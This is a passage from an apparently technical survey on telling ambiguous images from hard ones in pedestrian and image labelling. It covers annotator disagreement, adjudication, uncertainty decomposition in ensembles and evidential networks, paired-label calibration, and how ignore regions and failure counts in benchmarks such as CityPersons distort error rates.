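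The more informative result came from counting an answer as an error only if the annotator later rejected it. By this measure, ambiguous items had *fewer* errors, with odds about a third lower. Most of the variation was between people and almost none was between items. Annotators seem to have stood by their own readings of the sentences. This finding comes from only four annotators and one task, so it may not apply to pictures, but the approach would. If labellers disagree about the cyclist at the lights and each of them gives the same answer two months later, they are probably using different definitions of "rider".

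Chew and colleagues list remedies for each source: clearer guidelines and trial runs for difficult items, practice rounds for differences between people, and shorter sessions with the items in random order for lapses of attention.

Agreement can also mislead, because annotators often share a weakness and make the same mistake. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) uses photographs of the eye that many specialists had graded individually for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Each image also had an adjudicated grade, which served as the gold standard. Individual doctors tended to grade the disease as too mild, so the study compared the adjudicated grade with both the median of their grades and the majority vote. If most doctors overlook the same faint signs, adding more doctors will make the wrong answer look more certain.

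Objects that nobody notices are the extreme case, since they get no votes. In Penquitt and colleagues' process, people vote only on objects that someone marked at the start. Their reviewers estimated that the new labels still missed 11.6% of the visible objects in KITTI and 9.3% in Pascal VOC. When they checked the Pascal VOC boxes that only the original labellers had drawn, about 95% were valid, so the new labellers had missed objects that other people could see.

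### Changing one thing and asking again

Since a vote count alone can't identify the cause of a disagreement, the next step is to collect new votes under different conditions. Researchers have varied viewing time, evidence and wording separately. The following table combines all three into one test, which is a synthesis and not an established method.

| What changes | What stays the same | What it suggests if the votes converge |
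|---|---|---|
| More time and an enlarged image | The evidence and the rule | A hard input |
| Another frame or another sensor | The rule | Missing evidence |
| A revised rule | The evidence | An unsettled category |

Suppose annotators split 6 to 5 on the woman at dusk, the shape behind the van and the cyclist at the lights. New annotators who can enlarge the image and look for ten seconds will nearly all see a woman, but they will still disagree about the other two. Another half second of video may settle what is behind the van, but it won't help with the cyclist, because everybody already knows where her feet are. Annotators will converge on a label for her once the guide says that a cyclist with one foot on the ground counts as a pedestrian.

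It is best to start with more time, because that changes neither the evidence nor the question. If the tester started with another frame, the woman might be closer and easier to see, and the votes would converge even though the original image was good enough. The tester would then wrongly record her as a case of missing evidence.

Revising the rule should come last, because a rule can produce agreement without settling the facts. "Label every doubtful shape as an object" would make the votes on the van unanimous without showing what is behind it. Asking about the facts separately from the label is a useful precaution. If annotators agree that the cyclist has one foot on the ground but disagree about the label, the category is the problem. No definition that depends on her foot will help if they disagree about where it is.

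Some images will need two changes before they can be labeled. In one of the photographs from the discussion of riders, nobody could tell whether the person's left foot touched the ground. Settling the label would take both a clearer image and a rule on whether someone with one foot on the ground counts as riding.

Votes can also appear to converge by chance. A 6 to 5 split is compatible with 70% of all annotators favoring "person", and in that case eleven new annotators would give "person" nine or more votes 31% of the time under the same conditions. Choosing images because their votes were split makes this worse, since some of those splits arose by chance and will disappear in any second round. The tester therefore needs a comparison group of new annotators who see the same images under the original conditions. It also helps to collect around 50 votes per image, or to draw conclusions about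 groups of images instead of single ones.

Finally, the test should include some images on which everyone agreed. If all eleven annotators glance at the woman in the dark coat and call her a post, nobody will send her image for a second look. Checking a random sample of unanimous images, with more time or against later frames, would show roughly how often annotators agree on a wrong label.

### What studies of adjudication add

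Medical researchers often deal with disagreement by adjudication, in which a senior specialist or a second group reviews the disputed cases. Their results support parts of the test.

The clearest example of an unsettled category comes from text. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) examined sentences on which experts and online workers disagreed about whether a drug was linked to a medical condition. One sentence said that stopping an anticoagulant and starting heparin before dental surgery could lead to a blood clot. The guidelines did not cover the link between the anticoagulant alone and the clot. The experts marked the link as false, while the crowd leaned towards a link, with an agreement score of just under 50%. Reading the disputed sentences was enough to find this gap in the guidelines. Other disagreements arose because annotators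 misidentified the drug or condition, which no new rule about links would fix.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) covers the checking of medical text for hallucinations, false statements made up by language models. The first annotators mostly agreed that there was no error. Medical experts and fact checkers, who reviewed a smaller set, were more likely to find an error and to agree on it. This fits the idea that first-pass annotators can agree because they all missed the same error. But the smaller set was biased towards passages that somebody already suspected, so the experts would have found more errors in it anyway.

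The experts and fact checkers didn't fully agree either. In all three groups, the percentage of agreement was moderate to high, but agreement was low after correcting for chance. The correction matters because two people who each answer "no error" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of the passages.

Adjudication is also weaker evidence than the proposed test, for two reasons. First, a reviewer usually has more time, more expertise and sometimes more information, so a changed answer doesn't show which of them mattered. Second, a single reviewer gives only one answer, and *Beyond Majority Vote* notes that people often treat adjudication as final and do it only once. If one specialist decides that the shape behind the van is a person, the file contains a settled label even though the image is as ambiguous as before. Several reviewers have to reach the same answer independently to show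 that it has converged.

### When the votes stay split

People will still disagree about some images after all three changes. Continued disagreement is weaker evidence than convergence, because the tester may not have tried the right change. For example, the next frame of the van will usually show no movement and leave the question open. A tester would be wrong to conclude that missing evidence wasn't the problem, because a view from the pavement would settle the question. Similarly, a badly written rule can fail where a better one would have worked.

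If annotators remain split but each is consistent over time, the tester can look at who gave each answer. People may have learned from different guides, or some may know something about the subject that the others don't. If individual annotators keep changing their answers, practice and shorter sessions might help. On a scale like the visibility of Mount Fuji, some changes will probably continue regardless, because some frames lie very close to a boundary between ratings.

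*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes one way to handle questions that experts cannot settle. Two annotators answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and either could decline to answer. If their answers differed or only one of them answered, a senior haematologist decided. The researchers excluded a question if both annotators or the haematologist declined. They also classified disagreements by whether the difference would have changed a clinical decision, which separates careless omissions from conflicts that affect treatment.

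Excluding such questions is reasonable when scoring answers against a reference, because they have no reference answer. For images from a car, though, the car will still encounter the excluded cases on the road. A better record would include the image with all its votes, mark it as unresolved, and list how long people looked, what else they saw and which rule they used. Someone with a second camera or a better definition could then try again to answer the question.

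## What uncertainty estimates from models can and cannot separate

A car on the road has to interpret a dark shape from what its network computes in a fraction of a second. It can't show the shape to eleven annotators or give them ten more seconds to look. Engineers hope the network's uncertainty can do part of the annotators' work by distinguishing ambiguous images from those in which the network has failed to recognise something clearly visible.

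### How the common estimators work

The last step of an ordinary classifier, called *softmax*, turns the network's raw score for each label into a positive number, so that the numbers add up to one. The simplest estimate of uncertainty is the entropy of these numbers. It takes almost no computation, but it can't show why the network is uncertain. The entropy is 1 bit whenever the network gives two labels 50% each, whether that is the correct forecast, as it is for the shape behind the van in that frame, or a failure to recognise something it should have, as with the woman in the dark coat.

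To split the uncertainty, the entropy decomposition has to compare more than one forecast per image. A *deep ensemble* gets these forecasts from several networks with different random starts. *Monte Carlo dropout* gets them from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely on any of them. If the random switching continues after training, ten runs on one image give ten slightly different forecasts, which people treat as if they came from ten ensemble members.

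An *evidential network* needs only one run. For each label it outputs a number that acts as a tally of relevant examples, starting at one. Tallies of 50 for "person" and 50 for "not a person" give a forecast of 50% that a few more examples would hardly change, and the standard split counts more than 0.99 of the 1 bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. Tallies of 1 and 1 also give 50%, but the network then has no evidence for either label, and 0.28 bits count as epistemic, as with the coin whose weighting nobody knows.

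| Estimator | The shape behind the van | The woman at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 1 bit, if the network has learned the odds | Anything from 0 to 1 bit, with no sign of the cause |
| Ensemble | Mostly aleatoric, if every member has learned the odds | Mostly epistemic if the members disagree, almost nothing if they share a mistake |
| Dropout | As for an ensemble | As for an ensemble, though variants of one network have less room to disagree |
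| Evidential network | Mostly aleatoric, if the tallies are high | Partly epistemic, if the tallies are low |

Nearly every entry in the table holds only under certain conditions, which can fail even on simple problems. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, fitted several estimators to an invented yes-or-no problem with a single input number, in which the true probability changed slowly in some places and quickly in others. Given plenty of data, an ensemble settled on a wrong answer in the fast-changing region and reported low uncertainty there. An evidential network reported high uncertainty in a region it had fitted well. The network's tallies are not counts of real examples, and the training procedure biases them.

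### Whether the two estimates come apart

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen estimators and tested them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of these produce a range of forecasts for each image, so the decomposition applies to them. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 means identical rankings of the images. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. An image that ranks high on one estimate nearly always ranks high on the other, so treating the two as separate diagnoses tells a reader little more than that the network is unsure.

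Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a network learns less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable part at 0.45 or less and attribute the rest to the decomposition formulas.

They also found that two estimates, the Mahalanobis score and ordinary softmax uncertainty, were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.15. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's representation inside the network lies from those of the training images. It was the best at recognising artificially corrupted images and was unrelated to human disagreement, as one would want from an epistemic estimate. But it was also the only method the researchers had trained to spot such corruptions, at the same severity as in the test, and its lead disappeared when they changed the severity by one step.

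Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that a high correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. If a network makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous images, the true quantities rise and fall together, and good estimates of them should too. Testing the estimates therefore requires the true quantities.

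In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built tasks for which they could calculate the true uncertainties. They took inputs from 13 real tabular datasets and generated the outputs from known families of functions with known noise. This let them calculate what an ideal learner would be unsure about after seeing the training examples. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the functions that still fit the data. Across 312 such tasks, the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.42. The two estimates from an ordinary ensemble had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true value. One method based on decision trees reached 1.00, so its two estimates gave the same information. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the entanglement is less severe than earlier work had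 reported, at least by this definition.

Across the study's 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and for aleatoric uncertainty it ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. Methods whose two estimates overlapped little were not reliably the accurate ones. Nearly all the methods came closer to measuring how much the plausible functions differ than how wrong the deployed model was, because they missed the model's systematic error. An ensemble whose members have all learned that dark upright shapes are posts has this kind of error. The study tested predictions of numbers from tables, so its figures may not apply to images.

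Paplhám and colleagues also worked with images and measured *regret*, the part of a forecast's expected loss that the best possible forecaster would have avoided. If annotators split evenly on the shape behind the van but all recognise the woman, and a network gives 50% for both images, its expected logarithmic loss is 1 bit on each. The regret is zero for the shape, because no forecaster could do better, and 1 bit for the woman, because a perfect forecaster would have no loss.

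This makes a fairly direct test of whether an epistemic estimate identifies hard inputs, if one knows the share of annotators who chose each label. The researchers took these shares from collections with many votes per image, including CIFAR-10H, and ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic estimates picked out the images with high regret. They then ranked the same methods by more common tests, such as recognising images from a different source or choosing which images to label next. Some methods near the top of one ranking were near the bottom of another.

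The disagreement makes sense because the ideal score for recognising foreign images compares how common an image is in the two sources and doesn't use the network's forecast. If a training set is full of evening scenes, the image of the woman at dusk is not foreign, but the network may still be badly wrong about her. Many papers support their epistemic estimate with a foreign-image test, but a good result on that test is weak evidence that the estimate would flag her image.

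### Model uncertainty and human disagreement

If an uncertainty estimate picks up ambiguity, it should be higher for images on which people disagree. Mucsányi and colleagues compared their estimators with the spread of labels that several annotators gave each ImageNet image, and almost all the estimators had a correlation with that spread between 0.37 and 0.46. The best possible correlation is somewhat below 1, because many images have the same spread.

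Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, ran a similar comparison with eight networks from three families on CIFAR-10H and FER+. FER+ is a set of small grey photographs of faces, and up to ten people labelled each photograph with one of eight expressions. A single network's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy of all eight networks raised the correlation only to 0.36 and 0.57.

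Singh and Pakrashi report that all eight networks agreed on a label while the annotators were divided for 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the faces. They treat these cases as a critical failure, because people see ambiguity where the networks are confident. For CIFAR-10H that is probably too harsh, because they count annotators as divided if even one of about 51 people gave a different answer. If each person slips once in a hundred images, about 40% of perfectly clear images will get at least one stray vote. Most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images in this group. The faces support their argument better, since each had at most ten votes and most of the networks were wrong on 103 of 1,195.

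Another of their results doesn't depend on a cutoff for human disagreement. They kept only the CIFAR-10H images on which the networks' average confidence was above 95%, which was 84% of them. Average human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.057 in this group and 0.075 in the whole set. A car that acted on its network's output whenever confidence was above 95% would act on most of the images that people found doubtful.

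Singh and Pakrashi trained their networks on one label per image, and they see the networks' confidence as a natural result of this. If half of all annotators would call a blurred animal a cat but its label is "dog", training rewards a network for being certain about "dog".

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, got better results on the same collection of faces, also with single labels. They retrained five copies of DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network, and applied the entropy decomposition. The correlation with the annotators' disagreement was 0.657 for the aleatoric estimate (95% interval 0.637 to 0.677) and 0.586 for the epistemic estimate (0.562 to 0.609). The intervals don't overlap, so the aleatoric estimate tracks disagreement better, as it should. It also more than doubled, from 0.245 to 0.555,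 on 81 faces that the annotators marked as unknown.

The difference between 0.657 and 0.586 is real but small. An epistemic estimate that had isolated what the networks don't know should have tracked human disagreement much less well. At telling corrupted faces from clean ones, where the epistemic estimate should have the advantage, it scored 0.599 and the aleatoric estimate scored 0.587, while guessing scores 0.5. When the centre of the face was covered, the epistemic estimate did worse than the plain confidence of one network, which is a bad sign for cases such as pedestrians partly hidden by vans. A single network trained on the vote shares matched human disagreement slightly better than the ensemble, at 0.671, but could barely tell corrupted faces from clean ones.

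Inoshita and Ueno argue that separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful because a system can respond to each differently. It can reject images with high epistemic uncertainty and keep ambiguous faces, with a note that people would disagree about them. At a setting that rejected 70% of the corrupted images, their method kept 18.0% of the ambiguous faces, while a single confidence score kept 9.8%. Their method therefore still rejected more than four out of five ambiguous faces. They also found that for avoiding mistakes alone, a single network's confidence works better and takes less computation.

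Medical images are another favourable case. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on segmentation, where a network decides what each pixel belongs to. They used lung scans, scans of throat tumours and photographs of the back of the eye, and four or five specialists had outlined the relevant area in every image. In theory, the aleatoric estimate should be better at predicting where the specialists' outlines differ, and the epistemic estimate should be better at recognising images that are blurred, noisy or from another camera. The expected estimate did better for most combinations and tasks. An ensemble of five ordinary networks, the simplest method, performed best overall.

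The lung scans resemble the street scenes. Radiologists mostly disagreed about whether there was a nodule at all, rather than where its edge was, and up to three of the four outlines for an image could be empty. The dataset doesn't record which radiologists were right, so a model's close match to their disagreement can't show whether the scans were ambiguous or hard.

One way around this is to make images whose ambiguity is known in advance. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) introduces AmbiGuess, a technique that generates ambiguous images together with their labels. An ambiguous digit, for example, might be a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9. The paper uses AmbiGuess to build test sets in the style of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). It then uses these sets to test monitors, which are programs that run beside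 a network and decide when not to trust its output.

AmbiGuess generates ambiguous images without using the network or monitor under test, so it avoids the problem with sets like ImageNet-Hard, which start from one model's failures. Monitors based on softmax outputs, including dropout and ensembles, were very good at detecting the ambiguous images. They were clearly weaker on images that were corrupted, altered to deceive the network, or outside every category. Some other monitors missed the ambiguous images.

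The success is much clearer than any of the correlations on photographs. Part of the reason may be that the generated pictures are highly ambiguous, whereas most disagreement about photographs comes down to a few votes. A monitor that passes this test can detect an even split between two familiar categories. That helps with the shape behind the van, but not when a network confidently classifies the woman as a post, because there is no split to detect.

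### What a small ensemble cannot report

In the segmentation study, the epistemic estimate averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric one in every combination that included an epistemic method. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant didn't help. A second paper, *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026), traces part of the problem to arithmetic.

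With a limited number of forecasts, some combinations of aleatoric and total uncertainty can't occur. If five networks each answer a yes-or-no question with complete certainty, the aleatoric term is zero. They can only split 5 to 0, 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, which gives a total uncertainty of 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Values in between are possible only if at least one network is unsure, and then some of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

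This matters most when the networks are confident. If four of the five are certain the woman at dusk is a post, and the fifth gives her a 10% chance of being a person, the average forecast is 2% and the total uncertainty is 0.14 bits. The aleatoric term is the fifth network's entropy divided by five, or 0.094 bits, which leaves 0.048 bits for the epistemic term. Two thirds of the uncertainty is therefore counted as aleatoric, although it arises because the networks have not learned to recognize her. No other set of five forecasts with the same total gives a larger epistemic term, as the researchers proved for questions with two answers. With fifty networks, one could be certain that she is a person and the other 49 certain that she is not. The total would still be 0.14 bits, but all of it would be epistemic.

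The impossible region shrinks as the ensemble grows, since it extends only to an aleatoric value of 1/N bits for N networks. In experiments on small image collections, the epistemic share of total uncertainty rose as the researchers added networks to the ensemble. The share fell to about 20% for the largest networks, which were also the most accurate and the most confident. The researchers partly attribute this decline to the arithmetic. A low epistemic value from five confident networks is therefore weak evidence that more training wouldn't help.

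### Why a second label helps

A more basic problem lies in the training data, and bigger ensembles would not remove it. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a model that predicts from X-rays whether a broken bone needs a cast. The model gives 50% to a large group of scans. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each. Or half of the scans may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't, and the model can't tell them apart.

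If each scan comes with one doctor's label, half of the labels are "cast" and half are "no cast" in both situations, so no amount of such data will show which one is real. An ensemble can tell them apart only by assuming, in effect, that networks from different random starts will disagree where the truth is still unknown.

A second, independent label for each scan makes it possible to distinguish ambiguous scans from clear ones. If the scans are ambiguous, a quarter of the pairs will be "cast, cast", a quarter "no cast, no cast", and half will be mixed. If the scans are clear, no pair will be mixed.

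Johnson and colleagues turned this into a method for training models. They compare it to an exam in which a student can peek at a neighbour's answer. A student who already knows everything that can be known gains nothing by peeking, so the amount that peeking helps is a measure of ignorance. Their network learns to predict both labels at once, and for ten categories its output is a table of 10 by 10 probabilities instead of a row of ten. From the table one can read off two forecasts for any answer y. The first, p(y), is the probability that an annotator gives the answer y. The second, p(y given y), is the probability that a second annotator gives it when the first one already has. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

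V = p(y) × (p(y given y) − p(y))

The derivation's one assumption about the model is that it is *calibrated*, meaning its forecasts are right on average for each group of inputs it can't tell apart.

1. Each input in such a group has its own true share q, the proportion of all annotators who would answer y. The model doesn't know the individual shares.
2. Because the model is calibrated, p(y) is the average of q over the group.
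3. Two independent annotators both answer y with probability q × q. A calibrated forecast that both will do so is therefore the average of q².
4. The same forecast is also p(y) × p(y given y), by the ordinary rule for the probability of two events.
5. Subtracting p(y)² from both versions gives V on one side. On the other, it gives the average of q² minus the square of the average of q, which is the variance of q.

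So V measures how much the true shares vary among inputs that look alike to the model. Two coins show the difference. One is fair, and the other is weighted to land heads either 90% or 10% of the time. The two weightings are equally likely, and nobody knows which it has.

| | Fair coin | Coin weighted 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads, p(y) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of two heads | 0.25 | (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41 |
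| Chance of heads after heads, p(y given y) | 0.5 | 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82 |
| V | 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 |

The true variance for the weighted coin is also 0.16, because its chance of heads is always 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, and 0.4² is 0.16. For the fair coin, seeing one toss doesn't help predict the next, and V is zero although the forecast is as uncertain as it can be.

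Johnson and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated for pairs of labels exactly when its forecasts and its values of V are right in this sense. They also proved that, for any chosen risk β, such a model's forecast is within √(V/β) of the true share for at least a fraction 1 − β of inputs. If V is 0.0005, for example, the forecast is within ten percentage points of the true share for at least 95% of inputs. If V is 0.16, the distance at the same 95% level is more than 100 points, so the guarantee is uninformative. Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so the researchers also show how to correct V for yes-or-no questions with a separate set of paired labels.

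They tested the method on CIFAR-10H. They first trained the network on another relabelling of CIFAR-10, with three labels for each training image, and then on half of the CIFAR-10H images, using two randomly chosen votes at a time. They tested it on the other 5,000 images, treating the shares of about 50 votes per image as the truth. The main score was the gap between a method's predicted variance and the actual squared error of its forecasts, so lower is better.

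| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired labels, better version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Paired labels, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 |

The ensemble matched the better paired-label network's accuracy of 94.9%, and its forecasts were almost as close to the votes, but it underestimated its own error by a factor of nearly four. When the researchers made the task harder by adding categories and scrambling the middle of each picture, the ensemble's actual error almost tripled, to 0.148, while its predicted variance stayed at 0.014. The better paired-label network predicted 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150. With the small training set, the paired-label method sometimes produced negative variances, which are impossible, until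 the researchers added a penalty against them.

Ahdritz and colleagues extended the idea from two labels to any number. Their models predict a range of possible shares for a group of inputs, and they call a model *higher-order calibrated* if that range matches the real one. They proved that such a model's aleatoric estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over all inputs that receive the same prediction. The proof assumes nothing about how the data arose.

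More than two labels per image help because two determine only the average and variance, across images, of the share of annotators who choose a given answer. For example, one group could have a share of 0.9 for half its images and 0.1 for the rest. Another could have 64% perfectly clear images, half with a share of 1 and half with a share of 0, and an even split among annotators on the other 36%. Both groups have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so telling them apart takes four labels per image. Two labels are still enough to measure total ambiguity by how often two annotators disagree, but not by entropy. Using more labels quickly becomes harder, since ten categories allow 100 pairs of answers and 10,000 sequences of four.

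### What the paired labels measure

The two labels have to be independent. In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to numerical predictions and proved that entering a single label twice recovers only the total uncertainty. For the fair coin, the second answer would always repeat the first, and V would be 0.25 instead of 0. Partial copying causes a smaller error of the same kind. If annotators accept a suggested label half of the time without looking, their answers will match too often, and an ambiguous image will seem like one that the model has yet to learn. Some questions also allow only one answer, such as how a patient's illness will progress, since Ahdritz and colleagues note that it takes its course only once.

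The guarantees hold on average over inputs from the same source as the labelled ones. They don't apply when a company collects its labelled pairs in one country and then drives in another, as in the orange jackets example.

The "true share" in the derivation is also a share of annotators' answers, so V measures how far a model may be from what annotators would say. The proofs don't establish whether the annotators are right. If they glance at dark figures for two seconds and 55% of them recognise the woman, a model that gives her 55% has a V of zero. The method would classify the uncertainty about her as aleatoric, like the uncertainty about the shape behind the van. If every annotator takes her for a post, the pairs agree perfectly, and a model that gives "person" a probability of zero shows no uncertainty of either kind. V also can't reveal a loose instruction. Annotators who box half of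 the posters produce pairs like those of a fair coin, even if one more sentence in the labelling guide would have made them agree.

Better labels would help in the case of the woman. If annotators could enlarge the images and take ten seconds, nearly every pair of labels for a dark figure would agree, with some figures labeled "person" and others "not a person". A model that still couldn't tell these figures apart, and gave them all 50%, would have a V close to 0.25, which is the correct result for a hard input.

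Labels made with more evidence than the model has can mislead in the other direction. In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, an agent in a simple computer game has to reach a goal on the far side of a frozen lake, part of which is unsafe. The experts whose routes it imitates always know where the unsafe patch is, but the agent can see it only half of the time. After training on pairs of expert routes, the agent has high epistemic uncertainty about crossing whenever the patch is hidden. The researchers use this uncertainty to reject routes across the lake, so the agent walks around it.

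The same could happen with the van. If two people on the pavement label what is behind each van, their answers always agree, but a model that sees one frame from the car can do no better than 50%. V is then 0.25, and the uncertainty counts as epistemic because the labellers knew something the camera did not record. A car that slows down when V is high will behave sensibly here, but a developer who collects more single frames because V is high will waste money.

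## How mixing the two distorts failure counts

Developers can also waste money because of how they count failures. A test usually produces a single number, the share of objects on which the model disagreed with the reference label. Developers use that number to decide what to fix and whether a new version is better. Counting hard and ambiguous objects together can make a model look worse than it is, and separating them carelessly can make it look better than it is.

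Suppose a team tests a model on 10,000 objects by asking whether each one is a person. Of these, 9,000 are easy, and 700 are hard but have a correct answer, like the woman at dusk. The other 300 are ambiguous, like the shape behind the van, and annotators split evenly on them. Every object still has one reference label.

| Objects | Number | Disagreements with the label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
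| Easy | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Hard | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| Ambiguous | 300 | about 150 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 229 | 2.29% |

The model disagrees with about half of the ambiguous labels because each one is in effect a coin toss. Any model would do about as well, including one that always answered "person". The *determinate failure rate* leaves these objects out and divides the number of errors on determinate inputs by the number of determinate inputs, here 79 / 9,700, or 0.81%.

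Now suppose the team spends some months on dark scenes and halves the hard errors, from 70 to 35. The overall count falls 15%, from 229 to 194, which lowers the overall rate from 2.29% to 1.94%. The determinate failure rate falls 44%, from 0.81% to 0.45%. A manager who sees only the overall count may conclude that the work had little effect.

The problem gets worse as models improve. Ambiguous labels make up 66% of the disagreements before the improvement and 77% after it, so training can fix a smaller share of the better model's count. Even a model that made no errors on determinate objects would have a count of about 1.5%.

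The number of ambiguous disagreements also varies by chance, usually between about 133 and 167. If two versions of a model answer the ambiguous objects independently of each other, a new version that makes ten more hard errors than the old one will have the lower total about one time in five.

A model can even lower its failure count without getting better at recognition. If one company labelled both the training and the test images and usually wrote "person" when in doubt, the model could learn that habit and match far more than half of the ambiguous labels.

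A team that doesn't want to leave out the ambiguous objects can give a range instead. If every ambiguous answer counts as right, the model has 79 errors in 10,000, or 0.79%. If every one counts as wrong, it has 379, or 3.79%. The width of the range is the share of ambiguous objects, so halving the errors on hard objects lowers both ends by 0.35 points without narrowing the range. A second camera or a clearer definition would narrow it.

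### Sorting the failures after the test

The determinate failure rate depends on which objects someone marks as ambiguous, and the timing of that decision matters a lot. Suppose a reviewer goes through the 229 disagreements after the test and marks 40 of the 70 hard errors as "ambiguous". The figures are small and dark, so each decision looks defensible. That leaves 39 errors on 9,660 objects, or 0.40%, which is half the earlier rate and lower than the 0.45% the team achieved with months of work on dark scenes.

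The reviewer looked only at failures, so other figures that are just as small and dark stay in the test as successes because the model happened to recognise them. If reviewers had instead misfiled 40 hard objects at random before anyone ran the model, they would have removed only about four errors, and the rate would have been 75 / 9,660, or 0.78%. In practice, models probably tend to miss the same figures that people wrongly call ambiguous, so the distortion would lie between these two cases.

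Sorting the objects before the test is therefore necessary, but a loose sorting rule can still distort the error rate. A team that filed all 700 hard objects as ambiguous in advance would report 9 errors on 9,000 objects, or 0.10%, even if nobody had looked at the model's answers. Readers need to know how many objects the team left out and by what rule. It would also help if someone else looked at a random sample of those objects, enlarged and without time pressure, to see how many have a clear answer.

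### What ignore regions leave out

Makers of pedestrian benchmarks do some of this sorting in advance by drawing ignore regions, where testers count neither hits nor misses. For CityPersons, Zhang and colleagues had annotators search each image for fake humans, such as statues, mannequins, people on posters, and reflections in mirrors or windows, and mark them as ignore regions. The 5,000 images contain 35,016 people and 13,172 ignore regions. Testers also disregard cyclists, seated people, and people in unusual postures. The standard score covers only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with no more than 35% of the body hidden, so it would exclude the woman at dusk, who is 35 pixels tall.

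The posters in CityPersons are not ambiguous, because the annotators had a rule and could see that nobody was there. A detector that reports a man on a poster as a real person has made an error, but the benchmark does not count it. Braun and colleagues, who count such detections as false positives, gave depictions and reflections in EuroCity Persons their own label, so a tester who prefers to ignore them can do so without relabelling anything. They also found that as they raised the detector's confidence threshold, depictions and reflections made up a larger share of the remaining false positives. The detector is often confident about these mistakes, which the CityPersons rule would leave out of the score.

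In EuroCity Persons, annotators drew an ignore region around anyone smaller than 20 pixels, any object they doubted belonged to the category, and any group whose members they could not tell apart. The official scoring rules treat people who are sitting, lying down or behind glass the same way. The same treatment therefore covers objects that differ in almost every way that matters here.

| What testers ignore | What it is |
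|---|---|
| A man sitting on a bench in plain view | Easy, but outside the benchmark's task |
| A pedestrian 18 pixels tall | Hard, or ambiguous because evidence is missing |
| A shape that may or may not be a person | Ambiguous |
| A dense crowd | Clearly people, but nobody can say exactly how many |

The daytime images in EuroCity Persons have about 37 ignore regions for every 100 labelled people, and the night images have about 54. Some of the extra regions at night probably cover figures that nobody could identify, and others may cover people an annotator would have recognised with a longer look. Both kinds are marked the same way, so nobody can tell how many hard but recognisable people the test leaves out.

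Some benchmarks record the difference between ambiguous and hard inputs but don't use it in scoring. In *The 1st Tiny Object Detection Challenge* (2020), which included people only a few pixels tall, annotators labelled uncertain people separately from ignore regions, but the organisers scored both the same way. The rules of *WiderPerson* (2019) put riders, partly visible people and crowds in the same group as the ignore regions.

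Ignore regions do have uses. Researchers sorted 402 false positives and 148 misses by hand for *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) and found that the errors in the reference labels were mainly missing ignore regions. Without such a region, a detector's box around one person in a labelled crowd, or around a shape that might well be a person, counts as a false positive.

They help in training too. Braun and colleagues measure detectors by the *log-average miss rate*. A tester adjusts the confidence threshold until the detector makes a given number of false positives per image, and records the share of pedestrians that it misses. The tester repeats this at nine levels, from one false positive per hundred images to one per image, and combines the nine miss rates m₁ to m₉ into

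LAMR = exp((ln m₁ + … + ln m₉) / 9)

This is their geometric mean, and lower is better. Training a detector without special handling of ignore regions raised its rate on reasonably large and visible pedestrians from 9.4% to 10.9%. Without that handling, the training program treats possible people inside those regions as background.

### False positives that cover real people

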